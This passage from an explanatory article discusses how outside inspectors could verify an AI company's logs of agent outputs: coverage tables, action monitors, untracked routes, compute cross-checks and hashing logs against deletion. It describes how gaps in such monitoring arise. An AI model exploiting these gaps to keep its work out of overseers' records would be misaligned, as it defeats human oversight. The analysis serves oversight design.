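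| Outputs in the store (c) | Found by the matcher (m) | Files with no match that are human-written |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 63% |
| 99% | 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% |
| 100% | 99% | 96% |

Even with a perfect matcher, the records would have to include about 98.7% of the AI outputs for 95% of the unmatched files to be human-written. Anthropic says every agent action on its most-used internal platform passes through a monitor before it runs, so a company can evidently observe agents at that scale. But "most-used" implies there are other platforms, and researchers may also run experimental models directly or use another company's tools. An inspector would need to know about all these routes and how long the company keeps each kind of record.

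The inspector can test the store's coverage by searching it for commits that carry an agent's label. If 10% are missing, the store has a serious gap. Finding all of them would not prove that the store is complete, because work that lost its label may also be more likely to have escaped the log. The inspector could also compare the logs with records of computing use. Generating text takes processor time, so a lot of unexplained use would suggest missing outputs, although a small model on someone's laptop would hardly affect the total.

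A log that was complete when written is not enough if the company can change or delete entries before an inspection. An outside body could receive a copy of the logs as the company creates them. Less intrusively, it could receive only a *hash* of each day's log, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. The company would keep the log and could later show that it still matched the hash. Like a signature on a commit, the hash wouldn't show that the log was true or complete to begin with.

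Anthropic's planned evaluators would have access to internal systems, but if they can search only the logs that the company still has, they can't rule out that it deleted some before they looked. Keeping copies outside the company would solve that problem, but the copies would contain unreleased research methods, the sort of material that Anthropic removed from METR's report. A workable compromise might be to store only hashes of the logs outside and let the evaluators search the full logs on the company's premises, with the right to report any day whose logs are missing.
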